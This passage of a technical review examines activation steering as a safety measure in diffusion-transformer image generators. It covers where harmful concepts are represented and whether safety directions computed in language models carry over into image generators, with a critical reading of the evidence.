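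The studies also differ in how they set steering strength. Huang and colleagues chose the strength for harmfulness by hand, and Bello and colleagues tried a range of strengths. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions with the size of the side effect held fixed, so a larger vector couldn't compensate for a less accurate direction. This is a fairer test of whether a direction has transferred, because steering strongly enough along a partly correct direction may produce the intended behaviour along with many unintended changes.

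A steering vector carried to another model needs its strength reset there. Galeone and colleagues built the corresponding directions in several models and needed a strength of 15 in Gemma-2-2B, 5 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. Llama already refused, so they steered it towards invented answers instead. Gemma-2-9B had almost the same cosine between its detection and refusal directions as Gemma-2-2B, but it resisted steering. A developer can fit a map between models without harmful examples from the target, but would still need some harmful prompts to set the steering strength.

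## Where a diffusion transformer holds a harmful concept

Whether a language model's harm direction can work in an image generator depends on where the generator represents harm. A match with the text encoder, which is often a language model itself, is more plausible than one with the image backbone. But the backbone processes prompt tokens alongside image tokens, so a harmful concept could be present in the text encoder's output, in the prompt tokens as the backbone transforms them, or in the image tokens that become the picture.

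### How the prompt reaches the picture

In joint attention, prompt tokens and image tokens form one sequence. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The weight that token i gives to token j grows with the dot product of i's query and j's key, and token i receives the average of all the values under these weights. For an image token that gives a share m of its weight to the prompt, the result is

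o = m·o_text + (1 − m)·o_image,

where o_text and o_image are the weighted averages over the prompt tokens and the image tokens. The prompt's content enters the picture mainly through o_text, as Zhang and colleagues explain. FLUX.1-dev begins with 19 double-stream blocks, which use separate weights for prompt and image tokens, and continues with 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both.

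Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested how much depends on this route. They studied generators that developers had improved with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher score for qualities such as legible lettering or images that people are likely to prefer. They froze the original generators and added vectors to each block's output, using the same vectors for every prompt and token. In six image models, this recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement.

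They then steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but gave its image tokens the prompt tokens' keys and values from the unsteered model. Only 20.5% of the gain in lettering and 10.5% of the gain in preference remained. In the same test, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept 26.4% of their gain in lettering and 24.5% of their gain in preference. When the researchers instead reset the information that prompt tokens take from image tokens, at least 84.4% of every gain remained. Most of the change therefore reached the picture through the information that image tokens take from the prompt.

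A fixed vector can still affect each part of a picture differently. Suppose it shifts every prompt token's key by δ_k and every value by δ_v. For an image token with query q in an attention head of width d, the new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ_k/√d),

and the token's result changes by

(m′ − m)(o_text − o_image) + m′δ_v.

If m is 0.2 and the shift doubles the odds, m′ is one third. Another image token, whose query is at right angles to δ_k, would keep its share of 0.2. A fixed safety vector could thus act strongly on the part of the picture that shows a wound and weakly on the pavement around it. The formula is only approximate because the network normalises hidden states before attention.

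These results don't rule out steering the image tokens directly. Vectors that Meral and colleagues fitted to the image tokens alone recovered 91.4% of the gain in lettering and 84.9% of the gain in preference. Neither lettering nor preference is a harmful concept, so the study is evidence about the route steering takes, not about where the model holds harmful concepts.

The prompt's influence is strongest at the start of generation. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces how internal features contribute to images in FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled version of FLUX that needs four denoising steps. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) cites *DifFRACT*'s finding that features of the prompt tokens account for 89.9% of the traced influence at the first step and 5.4% at the fourth. The tracing covers only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so the figures may not hold for the whole network.

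### Steering the text encoder, the backbone or both

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) steered the text encoder and the backbone separately in Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and in the scale-by-scale model Infinity. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), learns a map from unsafe hidden states to safe ones.

They used 2,300 pairs of prompts in 23 categories of harm, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One pair describes a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow, with and without a swastika in its centre. For a pair with average hidden states u (unsafe) and s (safe), they trained a small neural network T to minimise

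‖s − T(u)‖ + λ‖s − T(s)‖.

The first term moves unsafe states towards their safe counterparts, and the second leaves safe states where they are. During generation, each token's hidden state z becomes

z + α·C·(T(z̄) − z̄),

where z̄ is the average over tokens and α the strength. C is a switch that can restrict steering to averages that resemble unsafe ones. The researchers steered only the second half of each component, because steering early layers ruined the images.

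The table gives the share of images that the safety classifier ShieldGemma 2 flagged as unsafe.

| Part steered | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| Text encoder | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Backbone | 35.7% | 33.0% |
| Both | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that both the text encoder and the backbone need steering. They suggest that steering the text encoder neutralises the request, while steering the backbone corrects the picture as it forms. Their results support this for Infinity, where steering either part alone did almost nothing. For Z-Image, however, steering the text encoder alone worked best, leaving 5 unsafe images from 230 test prompts, compared with 16 when they steered both parts. This may be because the backbone already receives nearly safe input after the text encoder has been steered, so a further shift does more harm than good. CLIP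 similarity on ordinary captions stayed between 0.32 and 0.34 in all these tests, so ruined images don't explain the differences.

The Z-Image result is encouraging for transfer because Z-Image-Turbo, a version of the same generator, uses the language model Qwen3 as its text encoder. But the result doesn't show that the backbone lacks a representation of harm. The researchers steered only the later part of the backbone, where the image tokens may already have absorbed the prompt's content. They also added the same shift to every token, which is poorly suited to a local detail such as a swastika.

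It is also not certain that Infinity needs steering in both parts, because the tests of single parts used the strength (only 0.5) and switch that worked best for the combination. Steering the text encoder alone might have worked at a higher strength.

### Directions for each block and step

Konovalova and colleagues steered the prompt tokens after they had entered the backbone. To remove nudity from FLUX, they did the following:

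1. They wrote 135 pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity", and used the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair.
2. They recorded the prompt tokens' hidden states after each of the 19 double-stream blocks.
3. They computed the mean difference separately for every block and token position, and rescaled each one to length 1.
4. They subtracted these vectors during generation, more strongly for prompts whose CLIP representation was closer to that of "nudity".

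They also steered CLIP's summary of the prompt, which FLUX uses to adjust every block. On FLUX.1-schnell, the number of exposed body parts detected across 4,703 prompts fell from 612 to 105, while FID and CLIP similarity hardly changed. The best competing method reduced the number to 342.

Konovalova and colleagues tested where and when steering matters by removing the cartoon dog Snoopy instead of nudity. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the name "Snoopy", on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower values mean better removal.

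| Blocks steered | Steps steered | Similarity to Snoopy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 28.0 |
| CLIP summary only | None | 26.5 |
| First seven double-stream blocks | All four | 21.7 |
| Middle seven | All four | 24.9 |
| Last seven | All four | 26.2 |
| All 19 | First two | 18.8 |
| All 19 | Last two | 26.5 |
| All 19 | All four | 18.7 |

Steering in the last two steps had no more effect than changing the CLIP summary alone. Early blocks mattered most, which fits the idea that image tokens take in the concept early and then no longer depend on the prompt tokens for it.

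The directions also change between steps. For every concept tested, their cosine with the first step's direction was high at the second step and lowest at the third or fourth, though even at the second step it fell to 0.26 in the worst case. Yet using the first step's vectors throughout worked as well as using separate vectors for each step. Konovalova and colleagues explain that the directions drift mostly when the prompt tokens have little influence left. This suggests that, for transfer, a language model's direction would need to match the prompt tokens only at the first of FLUX.1-dev's 28 steps.

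The dependence on token position is harder to reproduce with a language model, where researchers usually compute one direction per layer. In a variant that steered the output of attention, using a separate vector for each position lowered the similarity to Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while using a single average over positions lowered it only to 22.8. A direction carried over as one vector may therefore lose much of its effect even if it points the right way.

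Konovalova and colleagues detected harmful concepts in the prompt tokens with a simple probe. At the first step, its AUROC averaged 0.95 over all blocks and concepts and never fell below 0.77. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every prompt that contained a concept ended with the same added word or phrase, and the probe may have detected that. The steering results are more convincing, because only 72 of the 4,703 test prompts named nudity in any form, and steering still reduced detections on the rest by about 73% in FLUX.1-dev.

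The same problem affects their finding that directions for six harmful categories, including hate and violence, nearly coincide. The average cosine between them was 0.886, compared with −0.243 between them and a direction for a concrete object. A shared direction for harm would make transfer much easier. But the researchers built all six directions by adding a comma and a term to the same 135 prompts. Adding a harmless term such as "blue" might produce much of the same direction, and they didn't test this.

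### From risky words to unsafe regions

Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful concepts in the attention between image tokens and prompt tokens. For each attention head and each prompt token, they averaged the highest 5% of the image tokens' attention weights on that prompt token. They call this average the head's sensitivity to the token.

Few attention heads are sensitive to any one concept. Across 1,500 prompts for 100 kinds of object, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of total sensitivity. The heads most sensitive to "nude" were mainly in blocks 6 to 27. In one example, blocking attention to this word in the top 5% of heads removed the nudity from the picture, but blocking it in the least sensitive 99% did not.

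A token's sensitivities across all heads form a profile v. Zhang and colleagues score the token's risk by comparing this profile with those of known concepts:

risk = cos(v, risky concept) − highest cos(v, harmless concept).

The method then reduces the attention that image tokens give to tokens with a positive score, especially in the heads most sensitive to the risky concept. In one prompt, it flagged "body" and "skin", which are harmless words by themselves. On FLUX, it cut detections of sexual content to 45.9% of the original number, while the best competing method left 61.3%. It cut images of blood to 33.4%, horror to 52.3%, weapons to 35.2% and drug use to 22.7%.

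Profiles predicted the right object among the 100 kinds with 98.7% accuracy. But each profile came from the token that named the object, so it may reflect the word as much as the visual concept. A profile also contains no direction to compare with one in a language model.

*SafeRoPE* (2026) found the directions that unsafe prompt tokens occupy in FLUX's attention heads, then scored each image token by how far it lay along them. Those with high scores corresponded to the picture's unsafe regions. The paper attributes this to prompt and image tokens sharing weights, which they do only after FLUX's first 19 blocks. This is the most direct sign that text and image share directions for harm inside a backbone, though it rests on example pictures. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) started from stored representations of unsafe image patches instead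 of words and found similar patches in new pictures at early denoising steps, so image tokens carry recognisable harm well before the picture is finished.

### Choosing a position and reusing features

SafeDIG, the method in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, chooses where to intervene before training anything. It scores each candidate position ℓ and each kind of edit o by

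R(ℓ, o) = α·S_sem + ρ·S_bind + η·S_stab − ξ·C.

S_sem is the cosine between safety directions at that position and the text embedding of the harm's name. S_bind is the cosine between those directions and the average image token. S_stab is higher when the edit varies less across prompts and steps, and C penalizes large or slow edits. The other symbols are weights. Both cosines compare vectors from different spaces, so SafeDIG uses a fixed projection to give them the same number of dimensions. Unless that projection also aligns the spaces, the cosines are weak evidence about meaning.

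At the chosen position, SafeDIG trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector a as a combination of a few features from a large set. Its encoder E selects the features and its decoder D rebuilds the vector, with training to minimise

‖a − D(E(a))‖² + λ‖E(a)‖₁,

where the last term keeps most features at zero. The input a is the difference between the hidden states of a safe prompt and its harmful counterpart. To cover a new harm, SafeDIG keeps the encoder and retrains only the decoder on a few examples. During generation, it either blends the hidden state with the rebuilt one or pushes it away from harmful features.

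The researchers trained the features on six kinds of harm, such as violence and hate, then adapted them to sexual content. The table gives the share of unsafe images from FLUX.1-dev at three fixed positions, and the change in image quality as relative FID (lower is better).

| Position | Sexual, before adapting | Sexual, after adapting | All harms, after adapting | Relative FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
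| No steering | 16.5% | 16.5% | 24.7% | None |
| Text encoder | 13.9% | 12.9% | 20.5% | 1.4 |
| Double-stream blocks | 16.2% | 11.8% | 18.9% | 6.4 |
| Single-stream blocks | 15.9% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 11.9 |

Steering the double-stream blocks gave the best results after adaptation, but steering the text encoder worked nearly as well and changed ordinary images much less. Steering the single-stream blocks barely helped overall and did even worse when violence was the new harm. Later blocks may mix the concept too thoroughly with texture and layout for the same features to work across harms.

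These gains are also smaller when a user tries the same prompt repeatedly. In ten attempts, 54.0% of prompts produced at least one unsafe image without steering, and 54.3% did with steering in the double-stream blocks. The full method, which also chooses the edit, lowered the share of such prompts to 38.0% and the share of unsafe images to 11.5%.

SafeDIG reused features across different harms within one generator. This suggests that the backbone represents those harms in partly similar ways, although the decoder still needed examples of the new harm. The results do not show whether another generator has the same features.

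### Straight directions and curved paths

A single vector can move a hidden state only along a straight line. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts in FLUX follow such lines. They generated pictures of people with straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair from the same starting noise. They varied other ordered attributes, such as age and facial expression, in the same way. They then recorded what the last double-stream block added to the image tokens.

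The intermediate pictures were far from the line between the two extremes. On a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means entirely off it, they always scored above 0.4 and usually above 0.7. Steering along the line often left hair straight at first and then made it curl abruptly.

Butt and colleagues therefore fitted a curve γ through all five stages. Their method, KANSteer, estimates the position e(x) of a hidden state x on the curve and moves it by a distance α along it:

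x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If γ is a straight line, this reduces to adding a fixed vector. On FLUX.1-schnell with one denoising step, the curve improved FID from 47.9 to 28.6. It also raised the agreement between the change in the picture and the requested change from 0.108 to 0.170.

None of the attributes was harmful, and the problem may matter less for safety. A vector can remove gore if it reaches the safe end of the path, and straight steering often did reach the other extreme. The curve would matter more to a developer who wanted to reduce a severe wound to a bruise. Curved concepts are also compatible with shared geometry, because a rotation that relates two models would map a whole curve as easily as a line. But when concepts are curved, transferring a single vector could leave out much of what the models share.

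In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' tests on Z-Image, adding a plain difference of means cut unsafe images to 9.6%, with a CLIP similarity of 0.34. CAT cut them to 7.0%, or six fewer images, with a similarity of 0.33. These results don't support the paper's stronger claim about harm, that no single linear direction can remove unsafe content without damaging images. The gap was larger on Infinity, where the plain vector left 12.2% of images unsafe and CAT left 4.8%, at the same CLIP similarity.

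A concept may still be linear when a difference of means fails to capture it, because another direction may work. Meral and colleagues compared their fitted vectors with the average difference between the hidden states of the original and improved models. For lettering, the average difference recovered 21.5% of the gain, while the fitted vectors recovered 94.4%. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the average difference kept 96% of their effect. Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap in language models between the direction that best separates two groups of inputs and the one that changes the output.

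### Portable methods and portable vectors

Some steering methods work in both language models and image generators. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) compares a model's hidden states for two sets of sentences, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, and fits a map that moves the first set onto the second. In the linear version, each coordinate z becomes ωz + β, with its own ω and β. Researchers must refit these numbers for every model, so success in both kinds of model shows only that the method is portable.

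The method also has limits in newer generators. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues fitted it to Z-Image and Infinity, only 2.6% of each model's images remained unsafe. But CLIP similarity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 in Z-Image and from 0.33 to 0.16 in Infinity, so much of the apparent safety came from damage to the images.

Konovalova and colleagues copied nudity vectors unchanged from FLUX.1-schnell to FLUX.1-dev. This cut detections in FLUX.1-dev from 605 to 156, almost the same as the 152 left by its own vectors. The two models' nudity directions had an average cosine of 0.709, compared with 0.251 for a different concept. Butt and colleagues also reused their curves from FLUX.1-schnell in FLUX.1-dev without refitting them.

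Both transfers, however, were between versions of the same generator. Konovalova and colleagues applied the same method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and cut detections from 267 to 29, but they don't report testing FLUX's vectors on that model.

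## Carrying a safety direction from a language model into an image generator

Poppi and colleagues ran what appears to be the most direct test of whether a language model's safety direction works in an image generator. They computed the direction in a language model, transferred it using a map fitted only on harmless text, and added it to the generator's text encoder. This reduced the number of unsafe images in every combination of models they tried. However, because they added the direction to the text encoder, the experiment compares language models with other text models and provides little evidence about image backbones.

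### From prompt pairs to a steering vector

The source models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The targets were the image generators FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, and the video generator Wan2.2. For each source and target, the researchers did the following:

1. They ran 1,000 matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts through the source and averaged the final layer's hidden states over each prompt's tokens. The safety direction v_s is the average of safe minus unsafe.
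2. They ran 27,000 harmless texts through the source and the target's text encoder, averaged over tokens in the same way, and subtracted each model's mean. The texts came from Wikipedia and from captions of COCO and Flickr photographs.
3. They fitted a map T from the source's vectors to the target's on 80% of these anchors, and kept the rest for choosing settings and for testing.
4. They applied T to v_s, kept only the direction of the result, and gave it a new length.
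5. During generation, they added the resulting vector v_t, multiplied by a strength α, to every token's hidden state in the text encoder's output.

The prompt pairs came from a dataset that Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) built for their own steering method in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*. They kept a pair only if its two prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.7 under a separate embedding model. The pairs cover sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images.

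The new length in step 4 is

‖v_t‖ = β·‖v_s‖, where β = (median length of the target's anchors) / (median length of the source's anchors).

A map fitted on harmless text can shrink or stretch a safety direction arbitrarily. Rescaling gives v_t the same length relative to a typical anchor in the target as v_s had relative to a typical anchor in the source. When Poppi and colleagues skipped rescaling on FLUX.1-schnell, the vectors reduced unsafe pictures by a smaller amount and less consistently. Raising α would have the same effect as lengthening the vector, so the main benefit of rescaling is that one value of α works for all the maps.

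They compared three kinds of map: a rotation (a Procrustes map), ridge regression, and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For a given source and target, all three produce vectors of the same length, so any difference in their effects must come from the vectors' directions.

### Unsafe pictures under each vector

Poppi and colleagues generated pictures for the 4,703 prompts in I2P, a benchmark of user-written prompts that often lead to inappropriate images. They used α = 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and α = 5 for the other three generators. They also generated pictures for 5,000 harmless captions to measure image quality.

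They compared the transferred vectors with three others: the target's own vector, computed by running the same safe and unsafe prompts through the target's text encoder; a random vector; and a vector from the text encoder's representation of a string listing the six categories of harm. The table gives the attack success rate, with FID in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Vector added | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
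|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 (29.2) | 0.286 (34.5) | 0.384 (31.5) | 0.304 (31.7) |
| Target's own | 0.085 (35.3) | 0.096 (43.5) | 0.163 (34.6) | 0.091 (42.1) |
| Random | 0.281 (31.8) | 0.299 (36.6) | 0.222 (42.1) | 0.171 (45.8) |
| List of harms | 0.149 (38.5) | 0.179 (33.0) | 0.407 (31.4) | 0.283 (31.5) |
| Llama, rotation | 0.038 (34.4) | 0.035 (49.1) | 0.087 (43.1) | 0.002 (73.5) |
| Llama, ridge | 0.110 (35.5) | 0.124 (42.4) | 0.171 (33.9) | 0.105 (42.2) |
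| Mistral, rotation | 0.033 (48.7) | 0.037 (54.1) | 0.141 (39.7) | 0.005 (59.5) |
| Mistral, ridge | 0.106 (37.0) | 0.118 (42.7) | 0.174 (34.8) | 0.108 (42.1) |
| Qwen, rotation | 0.089 (35.9) | 0.088 (39.5) | 0.090 (40.9) | 0.005 (61.7) |
| Qwen, ridge | 0.150 (32.2) | 0.161 (38.6) | 0.151 (34.8) | 0.101 (42.4) |

The neural network's results were close to those of ridge regression. The rotation always left the fewest unsafe pictures, but it usually reduced image quality more than the other methods did.

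The researchers tested Wan2.2 on 286 prompts from a video safety benchmark and checked four frames per video. With Llama's rotated vector, the attack success rate fell from about 0.75 at α = −3 to about 0.07 at α = 5. This drop overstates the benefit of steering, because a negative α pushes the video towards unsafe content. The text doesn't give the rate for the unsteered generator.

### Results at similar image quality

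The fairest comparisons are between vectors that damage the pictures about equally. On FLUX.1-schnell, Llama's rotated vector left less than half as many unsafe pictures as the target's own vector (an attack success rate of 0.038 against 0.085), with a slightly better FID and almost the same CLIP similarity (0.308 against 0.306). On FLUX.1-dev, Qwen's rotated vector was better than the target's own on all three measures, though only slightly better on attack success rate.

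These results show that a transferred vector can outperform the target's own vector, which Poppi and colleagues describe as an upper bound. Studies of both language models and diffusion transformers have found that the difference between two averages is not always the most effective direction for steering.

The lead on FLUX.1-schnell also depends on the prompts. On 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a benchmark of attacks on image generators, Llama's rotated vector cut the attack success rate from 0.279 without steering to 0.076, while the target's own vector cut it to 0.040. Mistral's rotated vector cut it further, to 0.016, but it had raised FID to 48.7 on the harmless captions.

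The most dramatic result, 0.002 on Z-Image-Turbo, is the least informative because the images also degraded. FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5 and CLIP similarity fell from 0.319 to 0.249, so many of the pictures no longer matched their captions well. At an FID of about 42, the target's own vector left 0.091 and the ridge vectors left 0.101 to 0.108. A fair comparison with the 0.002 would require raising α for the target's own vector until it degraded the images as much.

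Damage alone explains much of the reduction in two of the generators. The random vector achieved 62% of the reduction that the target's own vector did on Z-Image-Turbo and 73% on Qwen-Image, with worse image quality in both cases. The direction still mattered, as Qwen's rotated vector left 0.090 on Qwen-Image while the random vector left 0.222, at similar FIDs of 40.9 and 42.1.

FID isn't a perfect measure of damage. On FLUX.1-dev, the vector for the list of harms improved FID from 34.5 to 33.0 (lower is better), but CLIP similarity fell from 0.309 to 0.290.

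### Why the ridge vectors resemble the target's own

The ridge vectors match the target's own vector closely on most measures. On Z-Image-Turbo, for example, all three have an FID within 0.3 of it and a CLIP similarity within 0.001. There is a simple reason to expect this. If the map is a matrix W, then

W·v_s = average of W·h_s(safe) − average of W·h_s(unsafe),

where h_s is the source's hidden state for a prompt. Each term W·h_s is a prediction of the target's hidden state for the same prompt. If the predictions for safe and unsafe prompts are equally accurate on average, their errors cancel, and W·v_s is the target's own vector.

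The ridge results are therefore better evidence of a correspondence than the rotation's larger reductions. They suggest that a map fitted on harmless text also predicts how the text encoder's hidden states change when a prompt becomes violent or sexual. A rotated vector that outperforms the target's own vector must differ from it in direction or length, so the larger reductions don't show that the rotation is a more accurate map.

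The paper doesn't report the cosine similarity between each transferred vector and the target model's own vector. The argument would be much stronger with it, because two vectors can produce similar attack success rates and FID scores without pointing in the same direction.

Alpman and Altun also found that rotations carried safety probes between language models better than closer-fitting maps did. The rotation's strong results here may not be the same effect, since Sadeghi and Becker show that probes and steering vectors transform differently. A steering vector is a change in the hidden state, so it goes through the map from source to target. A probe is a rule for scoring hidden states, so it goes through the transpose of the map from target to source. The two procedures agree for a rotation but not for ridge regression, so a disadvantage of ridge for probes need not apply to steering.

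The source model's family seems to matter a little. Qwen3.5's ridge vector did slightly better than the other two in Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is another Qwen model, but clearly worse in both FLUX generators, which use T5-XXL. If the vector were just too short, it should have been weaker in all four generators. So text models from one developer may have somewhat more in common with each other than text models in general do.

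Larger source models didn't produce more effective vectors. Poppi and colleagues replaced their source models with Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3.5-27B and tested the resulting vectors on FLUX.1-schnell. The larger Qwen model gave almost the same results as the smaller one. The larger Llama and Mistral models gave milder vectors that preserved the pictures better but left more of them unsafe. If models converge as they grow, one might expect transfer to improve with size, but these results show little sign of that.

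### The vector never reaches the backbone directly

Let c = E(x) be the text encoder's output for a prompt x, and let G(c) be the image the backbone generates from c. Poppi and colleagues replace c with c + αv_t and leave G unchanged.

Even if G represented gore in a way that had nothing in common with any language model, it would draw a man lying still on a sidewalk when it received the vectors for that prompt, because developers train it to follow prompts. If v_t moves the vectors for "a bloodied corpse" close enough to the vectors for the first prompt, the blood disappears from the picture. This would happen whether or not the backbone shares the language model's geometry, so we can't infer from the result that it does.

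The experiment does test whether a language model and a text encoder have corresponding directions. The encoders in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo are language models, while FLUX and Wan2.2 use older text models (Wan2.2's is UMT5-XXL). In FLUX, Poppi and colleagues steered only T5-XXL, not CLIP. They conclude that safety-relevant structure transfers "across architectures and modalities", but they apply the vector in the text encoder, before the modality changes. They acknowledge in their limitations that they intervene through the representation of the text.

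Murphy and Brostow's SDXL experiment has the same limit because it also steered text encoders. Researchers could test a backbone, since steering FLUX's double-stream blocks with directions from FLUX itself reduces unsafe images. Nobody seems to have tried steering those blocks with directions from a language model.

None of the targets was an autoregressive image model, although Chrabąszcz and colleagues had already steered one, Infinity. Success in diffusion transformers does not guarantee success in Infinity, since steering its text encoder alone had almost no effect in their tests.

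### Celebrities and trademarks

Poppi and colleagues also used their method to remove eight public figures and twelve brands from pictures made by FLUX.1-schnell. They took COCO captions and replaced a general term with a name, so that "a person" became "Taylor Swift" and "shoes" became "Adidas shoes". They used 50 pairs of original and edited captions for each name, and computed one direction for the public figures and another for the brands. Then they used the rotation to carry both directions into FLUX.

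In the example pictures, the celebrity or logo disappears while most of the scene remains. The researchers give no success rates for this experiment, so it is hard to know how reliable the method is.

If the method does work reliably, it probably transfers the meaning of words in general. The same map moves "Adidas shoes" towards "shoes" and "a bloodied corpse" towards "a man lying still", though branded shoes and corpses have little in common except that a developer might want to avoid both. This range makes the method more useful, but it undermines the idea that models share a special representation of safety, because general similarity between text models would be enough to explain both results.

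The experiment with separate vectors for the six categories is more informative about harm. The researchers computed and transferred one vector per category, then compared steering with the original single vector, an equal mixture of all six, and the vector for each prompt's known category. Matching the vector to the category gave the lowest attack success rates at similar CLIP similarity, which should not happen if the vectors reduced harm only by disrupting the picture.

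Part of the advantage over the mixture may come from a difference in steering strength, because averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. If k vectors have equal length and a cosine of ρ between each pair, their average is √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k) times as long, or 0.76 times for six vectors with ρ = 0.5. The comparison with the single vector avoids this problem, but the paper presents it mainly in charts, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

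### A map fitted on shuffled anchors

The paper reports no test with shuffled anchors, which would fit the map after pairing each text's source vector with a different text's target vector. This would have been a better control than the random vector.

In a text encoder, prompts vary much more along some directions than others. A random vector lies mostly along directions in which prompts hardly differ, which the generator may largely ignore. A rotation fitted on shuffled anchors would still tend to send the source's high-variance directions to the target's, but it would mix up their meanings. The resulting vector would therefore disturb the prompt more than a random vector does, without pointing from unsafe to safe. If it removed nearly as many unsafe pictures as the vector from a rotation fitted on correctly paired anchors, the correspondence between the models would explain little of the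 effect.

Murphy and Brostow did include shuffled maps, and these almost never made SDXL draw the intended object. This gives some reason to expect that Poppi and colleagues' vectors would pass the test too. However, Murphy and Brostow's task was harder to achieve by accident, because a disruptive vector will rarely turn a wardrobe into a fish. Such a vector can easily remove the details that make a picture violent or sexual, as the random vector's effect on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo shows.

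### Different vectors with the same effect

Even with better controls, successful steering would not establish that two models represent harm along the same direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that many different steering vectors can have the same effect. For a small change, a model's output is approximately

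output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + α·Jv,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden state h. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ change the output equally. Any model that ignores at least one direction therefore has infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

Vectors with the same effect can point in nearly opposite directions. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same effect, although the cosine between them is −0.6.

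FLUX, for example, uses a linear layer before its first block to reduce each of T5's vectors from 4,096 entries to 3,072. At least 1,024 dimensions of the space in which Poppi and colleagues steered therefore have no effect on the image, so adding any vector from those dimensions to v_t would leave it unchanged. On average, a quarter of a random vector's squared length lies in these dimensions, which may contribute to the random vector's weak effect on FLUX.

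Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their proof. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and positive sentiment, and measured the traits with automatic classifiers. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores very little (average Cohen's d of 0.12 to 0.13). But the added vectors had length 1, so the test would be easy to pass if the steering vectors were much longer.

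Adding extra vectors as long as the steering vector changed the models' scores for the next word considerably. For truthfulness in Qwen, the extra vector changed these scores slightly more than the original steering had. The equivalence therefore holds for the measured traits, but not for everything the model writes.

They also compared the difference of means with the main axis of variation among the same hidden states. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but gave similar scores. A simple explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. The vectors could also be equivalent, as in the example above, but the sign of a main axis is arbitrary, so it would be a coincidence if that axis pushed sentiment the right way by the right amount.

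The theorem limits what one can conclude from Poppi and colleagues' results. A transferred vector could reduce unsafe pictures exactly as much as the target's own vector and still point in a very different direction, so a low cosine between the two wouldn't prove that the transfer had failed. To interpret the cosine, one would first have to remove the parts of both vectors that the generator ignores.

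### Stitching models that have little in common

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found a related problem with model stitching. This method joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trainable layer, called a stitch. If the combined network performs about as well as the second network, researchers often conclude that the two original networks represent similar information.

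Smith and colleagues stitched together a network that had learned to recognise plain patches of colour and one that had learned to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They trained the stitch to match each colour to a digit, and the combined network then labelled the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits. The colour images contained no digits, so the two networks can't have shared any information about the shapes of digits.

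The same thing happened with larger networks. Smith and colleagues joined a network trained on photographs to one trained on birdsong recordings. At the last layer, the combination sorted ten kinds of photographs with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network achieved 78% on its own task. They also replaced the first network with clusters of random noise, one for each class of photograph. The noise reached 100% accuracy when stitched into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, but failed in the earliest layers.

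They suggest that stitching succeeds when the first network separates its inputs into clear clusters, whatever distinguishes them. The stitch only has to send each cluster to a region that the second network already associates with the right label. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts that stitching can make models look misleadingly similar. It proposes training the stitch to reproduce the second network's internal processing as well as its final answers, because a stitch trained only to get the answers right can exploit that network's quirks.

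This problem applies only partly to Poppi and colleagues' experiment. Smith and colleagues trained their stitches with labels for the task itself, so a stitch could learn any pairing of clusters and answers. Poppi and colleagues fitted their maps on harmless texts and never adjusted them to make pictures safer, so the maps couldn't learn to send a language model's unsafe cluster to whatever region produces safe pictures.

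Even when an output changes as intended, the change doesn't reveal which information caused it. Sadeghi and Becker make a similar point about directions transferred by maps fitted on neutral text. Such a transfer shows what the direction does in the target model, "not whether the two representations are identical".

### What the researchers can reply

Poppi and colleagues' best defence is that they fitted the map on harmless anchors, so it works only if the match between the two models extends to harm. They also avoid the exact-fit problem that affected some transfers between language models, because they used far more anchors than their source models have dimensions (21,600 for fitting, compared with 4,096) and took none from the safety pairs. Some anchors may still involve harmful subjects, since Wikipedia has many articles about wars and murders.

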